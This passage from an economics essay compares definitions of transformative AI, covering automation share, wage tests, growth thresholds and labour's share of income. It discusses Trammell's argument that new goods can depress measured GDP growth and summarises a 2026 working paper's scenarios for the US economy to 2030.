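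The strict test is also hard to apply. The forum post *full automation is a slippery metric* points out that the law may require a person in a role even if that person has very little to do. It is unclear whether such a job counts as automated. The post also describes visual effects for film, where employment grew despite rapid automation because studios wanted more shots and higher quality.

Some tasks may be impossible for machines by definition. Trammell and Korinek mention Korinek's conjecture that people will stay in demand for childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. If parents are paying for a human carer, no machine can supply what they want, however capable it is. AI might therefore never perform "every economically valuable task" in the literal sense, even if people earned a negligible share of income.

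Like the strict definition, Karnofsky's wage test does not depend on the aggregator. It requires only a list of tasks, what people earned from them in 2016, and the cost of having AI do them. We can't conclude anything about growth with certainty from the wage test, but we can't from the strict definition either if the economy reserves some tasks for people.

The strict definition therefore helps us ask whether the economy still needs people's abilities, but it is a poor guide to whether growth will change. If machines still fail at a tenth of tasks, growth may or may not be about to take off, depending on the aggregator. An economist who is reassured by that failure is implicitly assuming an aggregator that prevents takeoff.

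### Measured GDP and new goods

All the growth rates so far refer to Y, the output of a single final good. Actual economies produce many goods, and statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth rates of all the goods, weighting each by its share of current spending. Trammell (2025) shows in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that this method can give very low growth in an economy whose productive capacity is growing explosively.

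The example has two goods, an old one and a new one. People's satisfaction is ln x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the amount of the old good they consume and x₂ is the amount of the new one. Each doubling of x₁ therefore adds ln 2 to satisfaction, while each extra unit of x₂ adds 1. At first only the old good exists, and its output grows by 2 percent a year.

When consumption of the old good reaches one unit per person, AI fully automates production and makes the new good possible at the same cost. For the next 14 years, capacity to make either good grows at 30 percent a year. People already have as much of the old good as they want at that price, so all the extra capacity goes into the new one. By the end, each person consumes 1 unit of the old good and 66 of the new.

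From then on, capacity to make the old good doubles every year, and capacity to make the new good stops improving. Each time output of the old good doubles, its price halves, so its share of spending stays at one sixty-seventh. GDP growth is therefore 100/67, or about 1.5 percent a year. That is lower than before automation, although everyone is far better off. If the new good had never appeared, measured growth would have been 100 percent a year.

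Trammell's argument resembles Baumol's observation that slow-improving industries come to dominate spending. But Baumol's argument is about existing goods, and Trammell's applies even if the output of every existing good grows arbitrarily fast.

In a comment on the post, Jess Riedel objected that the second good doesn't have to be new. The same slowdown occurs if it was always available but people didn't want it until they had enough of the first. On this view, the result comes from people's preferences, similar shifts have probably happened many times, and past growth is a reasonable guide to how GDP will behave. The objection seems correct about the mechanism, but the problem remains because a shift in spending towards slow-growing goods would still hide the growth of the others.

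Using a fixed year's prices does not solve the problem either. A transistor cost about 1,000 dollars in 1949, so at 1949 prices, today's transistors alone would be worth far more than everything else the world produces. Trammell does not expect these measurement effects to keep growth low, and thinks sufficiently advanced AI would probably push world growth above the roughly 10 percent that several East Asian economies sustained while catching up.

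This problem most affects the two tests that rely on growth rates, Davidson's 30 percent and the break in steady growth. Labour's share is more robust because it divides one year's wages by the same year's income, which doesn't require comparing prices over time.

Labour's share has a different weakness. Trammell suggests that governments could agree in advance on policies that take effect when an indicator crosses a threshold, such as a universal basic income that grows once capital's share passes 80 percent. If the automated share jumps to nine tenths in the economies from the table, capital's share passes 80 percent within six years under both CES and the Kimball aggregator. Under CES, labour's share later recovers. The policy might still be worth having in the decades before it does, but people could not tell from the trigger which economy they were living in.

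### A very high ceiling

Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that basic physics rules out endless exponential growth, so the question is whether AI could produce something like it until growth reaches a limit such as land or energy. A ceiling from manual tasks may make little practical difference if it is high enough.

The next table shows output after machines suddenly become able to do nine tenths of tasks, with saving and depreciation as before.

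| Years since the jump | Output under CES, σ = 0.6 | Output in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 L | 37 L |
| 40 | about 100 L | about 170 L |
| 100 | about 160 L | about 2,700 L |

The two economies are almost the same for the first 20 years, so anyone planning for taxes, unemployment or military power over that period would have little reason to care which one they were in. However, AI is transformative in only one of them under Trammell and Korinek's 2025 definition. The distinction matters over a century, because output differs 17-fold and the outcomes for labour's share are opposite.

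A long-run definition therefore suits questions about the long run, such as whether people can live on wages indefinitely. For the coming decades, the size and speed of the change matter more than whether it has a limit. Karnofsky's first definition comes closest to capturing size and speed, but it is vague about how large and how fast the change must be.

### The September 2026 scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, applies the word "transformative" to an economy that is far from fully automated. It simulates the American economy to 2030, using CES with σ = 0.5. In the simulation, AI can directly affect only cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of workers. Construction workers and electricians are not directly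 affected.

The model counts each performance of a task separately, so AI may review some contracts while lawyers review others. Its results depend mostly on the share of workers' tasks that AI affects, the share of those tasks that firms actually do with it, and the productivity gain each time. The model also specifies how much AI use replaces workers and how much assists them. The last row of the table is calculated from these assumptions, with tasks weighted by their share of costs in 2024. By that measure, machines did 40 percent of tasks that year.

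| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Workers' tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Machines' share of all tasks | 41% | 44% | 56% |

The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers come out close to the substantial scenario.

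In the extreme scenario, which Korinek and colleagues describe as having transformative effects, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year, labour's share drops by 15 percentage points to 45 percent, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers are out of work. Cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, and other wages are 34 percent higher.

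This scenario breaks both Kaldor facts, so it passes the 2023 test, but it fails the 30 percent test and the capability test. It is borderline on Karnofsky's wage test because AI affects tasks worth half of American wages but only assists with some of them. Whether it amounts to another Industrial Revolution depends on what happens after 2030, since output growing at 15 percent a year would take about 21 years to multiply by 20.

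Growth in this scenario comes mostly from the spread of AI to more tasks. If automation stopped at its 2030 level and the workforce and its skills stayed the same, even unlimited capital would raise output to only about three times its 2024 level. Automated research leaves the stock of ideas in 2030 only 0.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, because research still needs physical work and its gains take decades to build up. The authors regard this as probably a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

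The choice of CES matters less here than in most of the models discussed so far. To a first approximation, AI raises productivity by

0.6 × (share of tasks affected) × (share of those done with AI) × (gain each time),

where 0.6 is labour's share of income. In the extreme scenario this is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14 percent, and additional capital accounts for much of the remaining rise in GDP. The approximation holds for any aggregator with constant returns in an efficient economy, including a Kimball aggregator, though it becomes less accurate as the changes grow. A forecast to 2030 can therefore treat partial automation seriously without settling how easily the economy could manage with very little human work.

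Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots. If AI took over all cognitive work but no physical work, machines would do about 77 percent of tasks by the same weighting. Under CES with σ = 0.5, output would have a ceiling of about 12 times its 2024 level. Output would also have a ceiling in the running example, because 77 percent is below its threshold of 83 percent. But one of the other Kimball aggregators, with the same elasticity at the ordinary mix of tasks, has a threshold of 39 percent. With that aggregator, purely cognitive AI could let output grow without limit while people kept doing all the physical work they do today.
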